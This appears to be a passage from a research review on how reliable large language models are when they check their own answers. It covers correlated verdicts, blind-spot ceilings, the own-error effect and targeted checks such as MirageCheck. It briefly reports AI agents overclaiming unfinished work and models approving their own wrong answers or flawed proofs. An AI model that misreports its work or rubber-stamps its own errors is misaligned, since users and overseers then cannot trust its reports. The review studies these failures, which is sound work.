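After five checks, 47 of every 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, compared with about 2 if the checks were independent. The verifier catches 70% of errors on the first check but only 14% of the remaining errors on the tenth. Going from five checks to ten cuts the error rate by a factor of less than three, whereas independent checks would cut it by a factor of about 400.

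In the nine-verdict experiment by Samanta and colleagues, which used real models, one acceptance slightly more than doubled the odds that an answer was right. Nine independent acceptances would therefore have multiplied the odds by about 770, but the nine acceptances multiplied them by only about six. This comparison is rough because the published acceptance rates are averages over rounds of revision, but no plausible correction would bring six close to 770.

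Taking the majority of the nine verdicts made almost no difference. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) includes a theorem showing that repeating a randomised check of the same answer and taking the majority makes the check's usual result more consistent, but can't turn an answer that the check usually accepts into one that it usually rejects. If the verifier accepts a particular error 80% of the time, a majority of nine accepts it 98% of the time.

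On hard problems, a model can repeatedly approve its own faulty proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system that revises a proof until it passes the model's own check five times in a row. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 advanced olympiad problems. The system returned proofs for 28 of them, but human experts gave it only 24.8% of the available points, compared with 17.6% for the same model without the system. At seven points per problem, 24.8% is 52 points, enough for at most seven fully correct proofs, so at least three-quarters of the proofs that had passed five checks contained some fault. Correlated verdicts are only part of the explanation, since the model was seldom right on these problems to begin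 with, and repeated revision gave wrong proofs many chances to pass.

### The ceiling set by a blind spot

In Han's worked case, reliability still creeps towards 100%, because the verifier has some chance of catching every error. A blind spot removes that chance. Suppose the verifier accepts a share s of the generator's errors every time. However many checks follow, the average of f^k can't fall below s, so

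highest possible reliability = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × s]

where p is the accuracy before any check. Take 1,000 answers from a model that is right 70% of the time, with a verifier that never catches a fifth of the errors. There are 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and 60 of the wrong ones are in the blind spot. Even if endless checks remove the other 240 and keep every right answer, 700 of the remaining 760 are right, which is 92.1%. To reach 99%, the blind spot would have to contain less than 2.4% of the errors.

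A prompt that raised the verifier's success on those 240 errors would let the developer reach the 92.1% limit with fewer checks, but only a change that let the verifier detect some of the other 60 would raise the limit. Han therefore recommends that once the correlation is high, developers use checks that fail in different ways, such as checks that use another source of evidence.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains an apparent example of a shared error. Its system won a gold medal at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with 30 of 42 points. During its search, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts from two versions of one model were full marks. The system's verifier and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards both put the total at about 32. The difference came entirely from two problems on which the official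 graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect a shared blind spot. Two problems are too few to establish one, but they show how a second opinion can confirm the first verifier's mistake.

### When extra checks make things worse

So far right answers have always passed. Real verifiers reject some of them, and every further check is another chance to do so. If t also varies between answers, Han's formula becomes

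odds after k acceptances = odds before × (average of t^k) ÷ (average of f^k)

Another check raises reliability only if it accepts the remaining right answers at a higher rate than the remaining wrong ones. The average acceptance rates at the first check aren't enough to determine this, because earlier checks have changed which answers are left in each group.

Han's second example keeps the same errors and adds a verifier that accepts right answers 67% of the time on average. This is more than twice its average false acceptance rate, so Aksu's rule would predict steady improvement.

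| Checks, all accepting | Reliability if independent | Reliability when t and f vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 62.3% |

Reliability peaks at five checks, though only 18% of right answers pass all five. The fifth check accepts 75% of the remaining right answers and 74% of the remaining wrong ones, so it still raises reliability slightly. The sixth lowers it, because it accepts 76% of the remaining right answers and 78% of the wrong ones.

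The long-run effect of repeated checks depends on the answers that the verifier accepts almost every time. If more of these are wrong than right, enough checks will leave mostly errors. A blind spot makes this likely. In the example with 60 undetectable errors, suppose the verifier accepts each of the other 240 wrong answers half of the time and each right answer 95% of the time. Reliability then peaks at about 89% after six checks and falls to 81% after twenty.

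Generating a new answer whenever the verifier rejects one does not seem to avoid this problem, because the verifier accepts new answers at the same rates, and the first one to pass is no more likely to be right than any other that passes. Han's suggestion that false rejections would then only add time therefore looks too optimistic. Retrying can even cancel the benefit of checking. Suppose a model always solves 70% of its problems and never solves the rest. If wrong answers to the unsolved problems have any chance of passing, a system that retries until something passes will eventually accept one for each of those problems, and its reliability will be 70% no matter how many checks it requires. The checks can improve this system's reliability only if it can give up on a problem without answering.

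### One shared state, however many verdicts

Information theory gives a version of the limit that covers any way of combining verdicts. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, supposes that verdicts depend on whether an answer is right only through a shared state Z, such as the kind of problem on which a family of models tends to fail. Once we know the answer and Z, the verdicts tell us nothing further about correctness. Then, for any number of verdicts and a given answer,

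information in all the verdicts about correctness ≤ information in Z about correctness

By assumption, the verdicts add no information about correctness beyond what Z contains, so Z and the verdicts together contain as much as Z alone. The verdicts alone can't contain more than Z and the verdicts together, so they contain at most as much as Z.

In Han's model, Z can be the rate at which the verifier accepts a particular answer. The first few verdicts give a rough estimate of that rate, and a thousand would give an almost exact one, but they would reveal nothing else. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the verifier always accepts every right answer and the same fifth of the wrong ones. Knowing each answer's acceptance rate exactly would still not distinguish the 700 right answers from the 60 wrong ones it accepts. Uncertainty about whether an answer is right starts at 0.88 bits, and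 repeated verdicts can remove at most 0.58 bits.

Someone who counts each acceptance as new evidence will grow more confident with every verdict, even as the checks add less and less information. Brilliant calls this mismatch confidence amplification. A model may repeatedly approve an argument that sounds coherent to it but is wrong.

Brilliant notes that a limit set by Z is low only if Z contains little information about correctness, which the theorem doesn't show for any real model. If researchers define Z after seeing the failures, they can always choose one that explains them, and the bound is then true but useless. To make the bound testable, they would have to fix Z in advance. Brilliant suggests using an existing list of 17 types of error, drawn from 83 models, but has not run this test.

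The central assumption can also be wrong in a way that helps the verifier. A verifier sees the question as well as the answer, so it may get evidence that doesn't come from the shared state by working something out afresh, such as substituting a proposed solution into an equation. This probably explains why a second pass helped newer models so much on the logic problems described earlier. A recalled birthday can't be worked out this way, so Brilliant's assumption is much more plausible there.

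### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

A developer can measure the correlation with a fairly small experiment. Han's procedure for verdicts has three steps:

1. Run the generator on questions with known answers and keep its wrong answers.
2. Ask the verifier for two separate verdicts on each, sampling at a temperature above 0.
3. Record the share of all verdicts that accept (A) and the share of errors that both verdicts accept (B).

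The estimate has the same form as Liu's correlation between two samples:

correlation = (B − A²) ÷ [A × (1 − A)]

Suppose a verifier checks each of 1,000 wrong answers twice. It accepts 30% of them on each check and accepts 153 both times. If the two verdicts were independent, it would accept about 90 both times. The estimated correlation between the verdicts is (0.153 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21 = 0.3, as in the worked case.

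The developer must use the generator's own errors, because testing with planted mistakes or another model's mistakes could understate the verifier's blind spot. The developer must also repeat the procedure on correct answers to learn whether false rejections will make extra checks harmful.

Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation, but not to predict the effect of many checks. The values in this example (A = 0.3 and B = 0.153) fit different distributions of f. If half the answers are right before checking, a worst-case argument like the one Liu used for votes shows that reliability after five checks could be anywhere from 89.7% to 98.0%. Han's figure of 95.3% assumes that f follows a beta distribution. All of these values are below the 99.8% predicted by independence, so the small experiment can show that this prediction is too high, even though it can't determine the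 exact reliability.

The ceiling is even harder to measure. Han simulated two verifiers that differed only on a tenth of the errors. The first accepted those errors every time, and the second accepted them 97% of the time. Only the first has a ceiling, at 91%. Their records looked nearly the same with five verdicts per error, and it took about 50 to distinguish them. The difference may matter little in practice, because an error with a 97% chance of passing each check still has an 86% chance of passing all five.

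Verdicts that rarely change are another warning sign. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished, and gave it each of 774 inputs eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the inputs. This is good evidence that chance in the judge's sampling did not distort the study's results, but it also means a second verdict from the same judge usually repeats the first.

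### What is proved and what is assumed

Condorcet's result, Aksu's rule, Liu's bounds, Han's formula and ceiling, and Brilliant's bound are all theorems, so they hold whenever their assumptions do. The reliabilities in Han's tables are calculated from distributions that Han chose. Han tested the estimation procedure in simulations with 4,000 artificial answers per experiment. With two verdicts, the estimate was 0.274 when the true correlation was 0.30, and with three or more it was very close. Most of the artificial data came from the beta family that the method assumes, so these tests show that the arithmetic works, but not that real verifiers fit the assumption. Han had not yet applied the method to real verdicts. Liu did test the results on votes from real models, but only small ones on simple tasks.

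The theorems on correlated votes and verdicts assume that repeated calls are independent once the question or answer is fixed. This assumption is reasonable for separate calls with the same prompt. It fails if the verifier can see its earlier verdicts. It also does not apply if the generator revises the answer between checks, because each check then evaluates a different answer.

Han's formula also assumes that every check has the same chance of accepting a given error. Checks that use different prompts, models or evidence will break this assumption, which often helps because one check may reject an error that another accepts. Blind spots are likewise defined for a particular prompt. A verifier may easily catch an error under one prompt that it never catches under another, so a measured ceiling applies only to the check that the developer tested, not to everything the model could do.

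Finally, the formulas treat each verdict as only a yes or no. Suppose 19 verdicts accept a proof and the twentieth gives a specific counterexample. Majority voting would accept the proof, but if the counterexample is valid, the proof is wrong. When an objection is easy to confirm, repeated checks are therefore more useful for finding one valid objection than for counting approvals.

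## Evidence that models accept their own errors more often

A model may accept most of its own wrong answers for several reasons. It may make the same mistake when checking an answer as it did when writing it, it may accept nearly every answer regardless of who wrote it, or its errors may be hard for any verifier to catch. Replacing it with an equally strict and capable verifier helps only if the model is worse at catching its own errors than equally hard errors by others.

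### A fair comparison

A model may accept its own wrong answers more often than another model's because they are harder to catch, not because it is biased towards its own work. Suppose model A accepts 80% of its own wrong answers and 50% of model B's, while B accepts 67% of A's wrong answers and 33% of its own. The odds of acceptance (the share accepted divided by the share rejected) are then 4 for A's errors and 1 for B's when A is the verifier, and 2 and 0.5 when B is. Both verifiers have four times the odds of accepting A's errors, so A's errors are harder to catch. If B had accepted the same share of both models' errors, difficulty alone could not explain A's results.

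In a fair test, every verifier must therefore judge the same wrong answers from every generator. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test, called VeriMap, on six small open models that answer questions about images. The questions came from five medical datasets and asked, for example, which organ or disease an image shows.

The models first judged their own answers, each in a new conversation. On average they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. The published averages imply that they accepted about 81% of the right ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.15.

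For the fair comparison, all six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model had written them. A regression then estimated how likely each verifier was to accept errors in general and how likely each generator's errors were to be accepted. The own-error effect is the difference in the odds of acceptance that remained when a model judged its own errors. The last column below shows the share of its own errors a verifier would accept at each odds ratio if it accepted half of the comparable errors by other models.

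| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | Own errors accepted, if it accepted 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |

Chance can't explain these results, since even the lowest confidence interval starts at 2.06. But ratios from this kind of regression apply to a given question and tend to be larger than the ratios between overall acceptance rates.

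### Models also favour their own right answers

Jin and colleagues tested whether models accept their own errors more often because they favour their own answers in general, right or wrong. They used 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the six verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers about 10 points more often than other models' right answers. The difference between these two gaps was 7.1 points (confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). They conclude that a general preference for a model's own output can't fully explain why models accept their own errors more often.

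This conclusion is less certain than the effect itself. Verifiers already accept most right answers, which leaves less room for a preference to show. Measured in odds, the preference was stronger for wrong answers in only two of the six models, and the difference was not statistically significant in any single model. Without Gemma-4, the 7.1-point average would fall to 3.3.

When a verifier favors its own right and wrong answers equally, its acceptance is still weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose it accepts 80% of other models' right answers and 60% of their wrong ones. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.33. If its odds of accepting an answer are three times as high when the answer is its own, it accepts 92% of its own right answers and 82% of its wrong ones, and an acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.13.

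A verifier could favour its own answers without recognising its own style. If it solves the problem again and compares the results, its new answer will tend to match its old one, even when the old one is wrong.

### When the verdict feeds the next answer

Jin and colleagues also ran loops of up to five rounds, adding each verdict and its explanation to the prompt for the next answer. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5–5.9% were corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. These figures imply that the loops also turned between 8% and 15% of the initially right answers into wrong ones.

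These rates probably overstate the problem outside medical imaging. The audit used medical images partly because checks on them fail so often. In a sample comparison, five models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. All six models in the audit were small, and results could differ for larger models or text questions.

### Larger text models

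Lu and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 37 open text models of up to 72 billion parameters from seven families. They measured verifier gain, the rise in accuracy from keeping only accepted answers. To test whether it predicts real improvements, they took 144 pairings of generator and verifier and let each generator try again, up to ten times, until the verifier accepted an answer. The predicted gains tracked the real ones more closely as the number of attempts grew.

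Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families.

This looks like the own-error effect at a larger scale, but the comparison has two problems. The first is that the gain from verification depends on the generator's accuracy as well as on the verifier. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones gives a gain of 25 percentage points if the generator is right half the time, but only 6 points if the generator is right 90% of the time. A strong model checking itself always has an accurate generator and so little room for gain, whereas its cross-family average includes many weak generators.

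The false acceptance rate avoids that problem but not the other, that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch. In self-verification, a stronger verifier always checks a stronger generator's errors, while across families every verifier checks roughly the same mixture. False acceptance could therefore rise with strength in self-verification even if no model were especially bad at catching its own errors. VeriMap's regression adjusts for this, but the averages that Lu and colleagues report don't.

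Across 108 cross-family pairings, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the text of their own solutions resembled the generator's, and the gains from verification were smaller. Shared errors would produce this pattern. But two accurate models also write similar solutions because both usually reach the right answer, so similarity may partly reflect how accurate the models are.

### Do reasoning models simply check earlier?

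The gains could also be small because newer models have already removed the easy errors by checking themselves while solving, as Lu and colleagues suspect. Their phrase counts show only a correlation, since the newer model families differ from the older ones in many other ways, including accuracy.

If earlier checking were the whole explanation, the errors left in a reasoning model's answers should be hard for other models to catch too. The published averages can't be used to test this, because they group results by verifier and mix the answers of reasoning models with those of weaker ones. Training Qwen models for reasoning made them accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification. It also made them better at verifying answers from other model families, so their general skill at checking had clearly not declined. But either explanation would account for these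 results, since the training could have removed the easy errors or made the remaining ones harder for the same model to see.

Two other experiments limit how much earlier checking can explain. When Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks, accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that the rechecks had been catching only a few errors. VeriMap's prompt asked for a concise answer, which left little room for checking along the way, yet all six models showed the own-error effect. Earlier checking may well make a second check less useful, but the own-error effect can arise without earlier checking.

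### Olympiad proofs by frontier models

The own-error effect is much less clear in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of mathematical proofs that tested the strongest models in this literature. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. The three models then judged the steps of their own and each other's solutions.

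Gemini caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions, which fits the own-error effect. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, and better on its own. All three verifiers found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. The simplest explanation is that Gemini's errors were hard to catch and Claude's were easy, whichever model was checking. The study could still have missed a modest own-error effect, since it had only three generators and made no statistical adjustment like VeriMap's.

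There was some sign of a preference on correct steps. Gemini accepted 93% of its own and only 85% of GPT-5's.

The verifiers varied far more in general leniency. The published scores imply that Gemini accepted about 21% of wrong steps overall, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56% and the older GPT-4.1 about 86%, while each accepted most of the correct steps. A developer choosing among these verifiers would gain more from picking a capable one than from just picking one that differs from the generator. These models all date from 2025, and the results may not hold for their successors.

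Pandit and colleagues are more hopeful about self-verification. For most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is a weak test, though, because a verifier that accepted every step would match the share written correctly. Exceeding that share shows that a verifier catches some errors without rejecting too many good steps, but not that it could replace a stronger verifier.

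### Three causes of a missed error

A model can accept its own error for at least three reasons, and a different change should expose the error in each case.

| Cause | Example | What should expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A model that never learned Adam Kalai's birthday judges its own guess | Supplying the fact |
| Repeated reasoning path | A model misreads a word problem and misreads it again while checking | Reaching the answer by another route |
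| Leniency from the answer's place in the context | A model builds on a mistake in its own reply that it would correct in a user's message | Showing the same answer as someone else's |

All three raise the false acceptance rate, but they don't all explain why a verifier accepts its own errors more often than other models' errors. If every model lacks a fact, every verifier is weak at detecting errors about it. Missing knowledge produces the difference only when models lack different facts, so that one can detect an error that another can't.

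### Leniency from the answer's place in the context

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides the clearest test of whether models accept their own errors more often. It placed the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the mistake was that 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrected the claim at length when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when the claim was in its own reply.

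Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to flawed solutions of competition problems. The measure was the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

Recovery rates fell by an average of 64.5% when the errors were in the model's own reply instead of a user's message. With a drop of that size, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in a user's message would recover from about 21% of the same errors in its own reply. The paper calls this drop a blind spot, although the models can catch these errors in a user's message. Two commercial models also showed drops, of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

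Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the average drop, so the models could usually correct these mistakes but weren't in the habit of doing so. The typical example in the ordinary training conversations that Tsui examined contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

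Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those collections cut its drop by 76.0%. On the grade-school problems, it recovered from at most 3% of the errors in its own reply before training and 36% after. Models already trained to reason showed little or no drop. Tsui also shifted the internal activations of two small models towards their state when the error came from the user. The models then corrected more of the errors in their own replies, which is direct evidence that where an error appears affects whether the model corrects it.

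But these errors were planted, and the models could fix most of them. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

This kind of leniency also can't explain VeriMap's main result. A typical self-check copies the answer into a new prompt, where it appears as outside text. VeriMap did this for every answer, whether the verifier or another model had written it, and the verifier still accepted its own errors more often. Where an error appears matters more when a model continues from its own earlier text, as it does within a single reply.

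A model that checks an answer in a new prompt can be lenient in a different way, by accepting whatever answer the prompt proposes. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted and asked it about a rival answer to the same question. It also accepted the rival in 187 cases (73%). When one answer was a plain yes and the other a plain no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. If a verifier behaves this way, its acceptance of an answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct, even if the verifier wrote it.

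### Missing knowledge and plausible answers

Whether a model accepts an answer may depend more on how plausible the answer looks than on who wrote it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B about 7,200 trivia questions, and it answered 75.5% correctly. When it judged its answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. At those rates, about 82% of the answers it accepted were right.

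For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o also wrote three kinds of false answer. Every prompt now called the answer "the candidate's answer", even when Gemma had written it.

| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Its own | 59% |
| A plausible false answer | 31% |
| A related but clearly false answer | 11% |
| An answer from an unrelated field | 2% |

Acceptance fell steeply as the false answers became less plausible, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model's leniency depends on how hard the answer is to judge. The gap between 59% and 31% doesn't establish a further own-error effect, because the two rows cover different questions. Gemma's own errors come only from questions it got wrong, while GPT-4o's false answers cover all the questions, most of which Gemma could answer. If Gemma accepted 59% of the plausible false answers on the quarter of questions it got wrong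 and 22% on the rest, the average would be 31% even with no preference for its own errors.

The prompt's wording may also have affected the acceptance rate. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers when the prompt used the words "your answer" and 59% when it referred to a candidate. But the second figure comes from a smaller set of questions, which could also explain the difference.

The answers Gemma gave after rejecting an earlier one are better evidence that it lacked the relevant knowledge. When it replaced one of GPT-4o's false answers, its new answer was right 83–89% of the time, compared with only about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own wrong answers.

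Even so, Gemma's internal activations contained some information that its verdicts didn't reflect. Kumaran and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations at the line break after the answer, before the model processes the request to verify. Among wrong answers that Gemma went on to change, a classifier had a 61% chance of ranking a successful correction above a failed one. The model's stated confidence and other outward signals did no better than chance. The signal is weak, but it suggests that Gemma's activations partly encode which errors it could fix.

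Supplying the missing fact helps only modestly, at least with small models. Jin and colleagues asked five of their verifiers whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. The verdict was correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt gave the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it gave a true but irrelevant coordinate. Even with the deciding coordinate, about 40% of the readable verdicts were wrong, so missing knowledge can't be the only cause of the verifiers' errors.

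### A repeated path

Jin and colleagues hid the original answer and had the model solve the problem again, to test whether seeing the answer was misleading the verifier. Across wrong answers from all six models, the new answer repeated or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. Under stricter scoring of 1,503 wrong answers, this figure was 75.7%, while 16.0% of the new answers had a different error and 8.3% were correct.

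A developer could have the model solve the problem again without seeing its first answer, then accept that answer if the second one matches. This check accepted about 90% of the wrong answers, compared with 71% when the model judged the answers directly. Hiding the first answer prevents the model from copying it, but also from noticing flaws in the first attempt.

The 79.0% figure is consistent with the model repeating the same reasoning, but missing knowledge could also explain it. A model that can't recognise a disease may fall back on the same common diagnosis each time. At least one of the re-solving tests also gave the model its original prompt at temperature 0, where it would be expected to repeat itself. More varied attempts might have repeated fewer errors.

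Gemma's results count against the simplest version of a repeated path, in which the verdict repeats the preference that produced the answer. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probability it had assigned to an answer barely predicted whether it would accept that answer. But the classifier that used its activations after the answer had a 96% chance of telling an accepted error from a rejected one. Judging an answer therefore seems to involve some computation that producing it does not, even though the verdict is often wrong.

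The best evidence that solving a problem a different way can expose an error comes from cases where the second solution disagreed with an accepted answer. Jin and colleagues turned each disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a particular feature was present, and had the model answer it without seeing either solution. This check, which led to their repair method MirageCheck, caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The model could therefore detect at least some of the errors from the same image when the prompt asked about the detail that separated the two answers.

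## Ways to make the same model a better checker

A model can catch some of its own errors by working through a problem a second way or by answering a narrower question about it. A developer can build such checks into the prompt or train the model to check better. Both approaches rely on checking an answer being easier than producing it, which is true for only some tasks.

### When checking is easier than answering

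A model can check a solution to a Sudoku or an equation with a short procedure that is separate from solving it, but it can check a birthplace only by recalling it again. Likewise, to check whether an X-ray shows a fracture, the model has to look for the fracture again.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Mind the Gap*. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had the same model rate them, and compared the accuracy of the best-rated answers with that of the full set. They call the increase in accuracy the generation-verification gap. The table shows their results for the Qwen-2 models on factual questions and 4×4 Sudokus.

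| Model size (parameters) | Factual questions, accuracy | Gain from self-check, in points | Sudoku, accuracy | Gain from self-check, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On factual questions, the self-check barely improved accuracy for models of any size. On Sudoku, it nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but did not help the smaller ones. An easy checking procedure helps only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included checks of mathematical solutions but few checks of Sudoku solutions.

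Lu and colleagues found a similar divide with newer models. Verification brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic problems and mathematics than on questions about science or general knowledge, although the gains were small on every task when models checked their own answers. A model can check a matrix multiplication by multiplying a random vector by the two matrices in turn, then comparing the result with the proposed product times the same vector. Lu and colleagues treat matrix multiplication as a task with no shortcut for checking, but only a model that doesn't use this one has to do the whole multiplication again.

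### Solving again instead of checking

Some models are worse at checking than at solving. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. This was true of multiple-choice questions, programming and problems with several steps. The paper has three findings that help to explain it:

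- Models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, which the paper calls epistemic bias.
- They miss small errors in solutions that are otherwise right (perturbation insensitivity).
- They judge more accurately when the prompt states explicit criteria (rubric conditioning), so part of the problem may be that they don't know what to look for.

This result is surprisingly poor for questions with a single right answer. The model could solve the problem again and compare the two answers. Its verdict would be right whenever its new answer was right, so it would check answers at least as accurately as it solves problems.

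Sun, Yeo and colleagues found signs in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) that models solve the problem again when asked to check someone's reasoning. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning without changing the final answer, by shuffling the steps, deleting a necessary step, removing a premise from the problem or replacing the argument with a circular one. Nine models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they recognised only 25% (OpenAI's older o1) to 83% (Claude Fable 5) of the spoiled solutions as flawed.

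In one problem, 60 toy vehicles include twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The spoiled solution gives the right answer, 20, but justifies it with invented principles such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks. That grade is more defensible than Sun and colleagues suggest, because the solution does include, in words, the fact that 20 plus twice 20 is 60. Their experiments on open models are stronger evidence that the final answer influences how a model judges the steps. Many verdicts flipped when they replaced the internal activations produced by the right final answer with those produced by a wrong one.

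People had less trouble than the models in a study of 195 adults, who solved 81% of the problems and correctly graded 75% of the spoiled solutions, although their problems came from the easier part of the collection. They also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading spoiled solutions than when solving problems.

When a model accepts a bad argument for a correct answer, a user who needs only the answer loses nothing. The habit matters more for proofs. It would also help explain why self-checks miss so many errors, since a model that solves a problem a second time often repeats its first mistake.

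*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that for coding agents, verifying a solution has become harder than producing one. A test can only approximate what the user wants, and users rarely specify that fully.

### Asking about the detail that matters

If models judge better with explicit criteria, a developer can start by putting those criteria in the prompt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results in coding, robotics and medicine from scoring criteria separately, using a finer scale, and repeating the evaluation.

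A developer can also combine different kinds of self-check. Song and colleagues tried two on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model. Using the probability of the word "Correct" as a score raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and asking the model for a written assessment with a score raised it by 2.8. Keeping only answers that passed both checks raised it by 7.7. The two checks often accepted different answers, so each could remove errors that the other missed.

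Jin and colleagues designed a more targeted check, called MirageCheck, for questions about medical images. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted, such as a statement that a scan shows a mass in the left lung. The same model carries out every step, each in a new conversation.

1. The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. Say that it now answers "the right lung". This is the rival answer.
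2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as which side the mass is on.
3. In the Measure step, the model sees the image and the new question but neither answer. It records what it observes.
4. In the Bind step, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, with nothing to show which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. The original acceptance stands only if the model picks the original answer.

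The rival answer only helps decide what the model should look for, and doesn't count as a vote against the first answer. Hiding the answers during the Measure step also seems to help, since revealing them raised the false acceptance rate by 3 percentage points in a small test.

Jin and colleagues compared MirageCheck with several other methods on six small models and five datasets. The strongest competitor, self-grounded verification, has the model describe the relevant findings before it sees the proposed answer and then judge that answer. MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower. (Averages published elsewhere in the same paper imply a difference of 19.4 points, so the exact size is uncertain.)

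The table shows the resulting loss of correct answers. The true acceptance rates follow from the published averages, and the last column assumes a model accuracy of 41%, about the average for these models in a related test.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 81% | 71% | 44% |
| Self-grounded verification | 74% | 59% | 46% |
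| MirageCheck | 64% | 45% | 50% |

MirageCheck rejects many more wrong answers than a plain verdict does, but it also rejects about a fifth of the right answers that the plain verdict would have accepted. Only about half of the answers it accepts are right. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, it raised the share of right answers rejected from 15% to 31% and lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 40%.

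A simpler rule, tested on the same dataset, withdrew an acceptance whenever a second answer disagreed with the first. It lowered false acceptance only to 65%, so MirageCheck's improvement can't come just from sorting those disagreements into good and bad ones. MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, but the extra computation doesn't explain the improvement either. In one test, a majority vote over nine plain verdicts accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%. That comparison covers fewer than half of the sampled cases because the methods often failed to return a usable verdict.

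In the five-round feedback loop described earlier, MirageCheck kept average accuracy at about 41%, which prevented the decline plain verdicts had caused but didn't raise accuracy overall. On the hardest dataset, it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than a plain verdict did, and both were close to chance. A narrower question helps only if the model can see and interpret the deciding detail. Similarly, a question that distinguishes two possible birthplaces would help only if the model knew something relevant.

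### Training a model to judge and revise

Training can improve a model's ability to check, rather than just changing the question it is asked. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. To reward correct verdicts, the trainer needs to know which answers are right.

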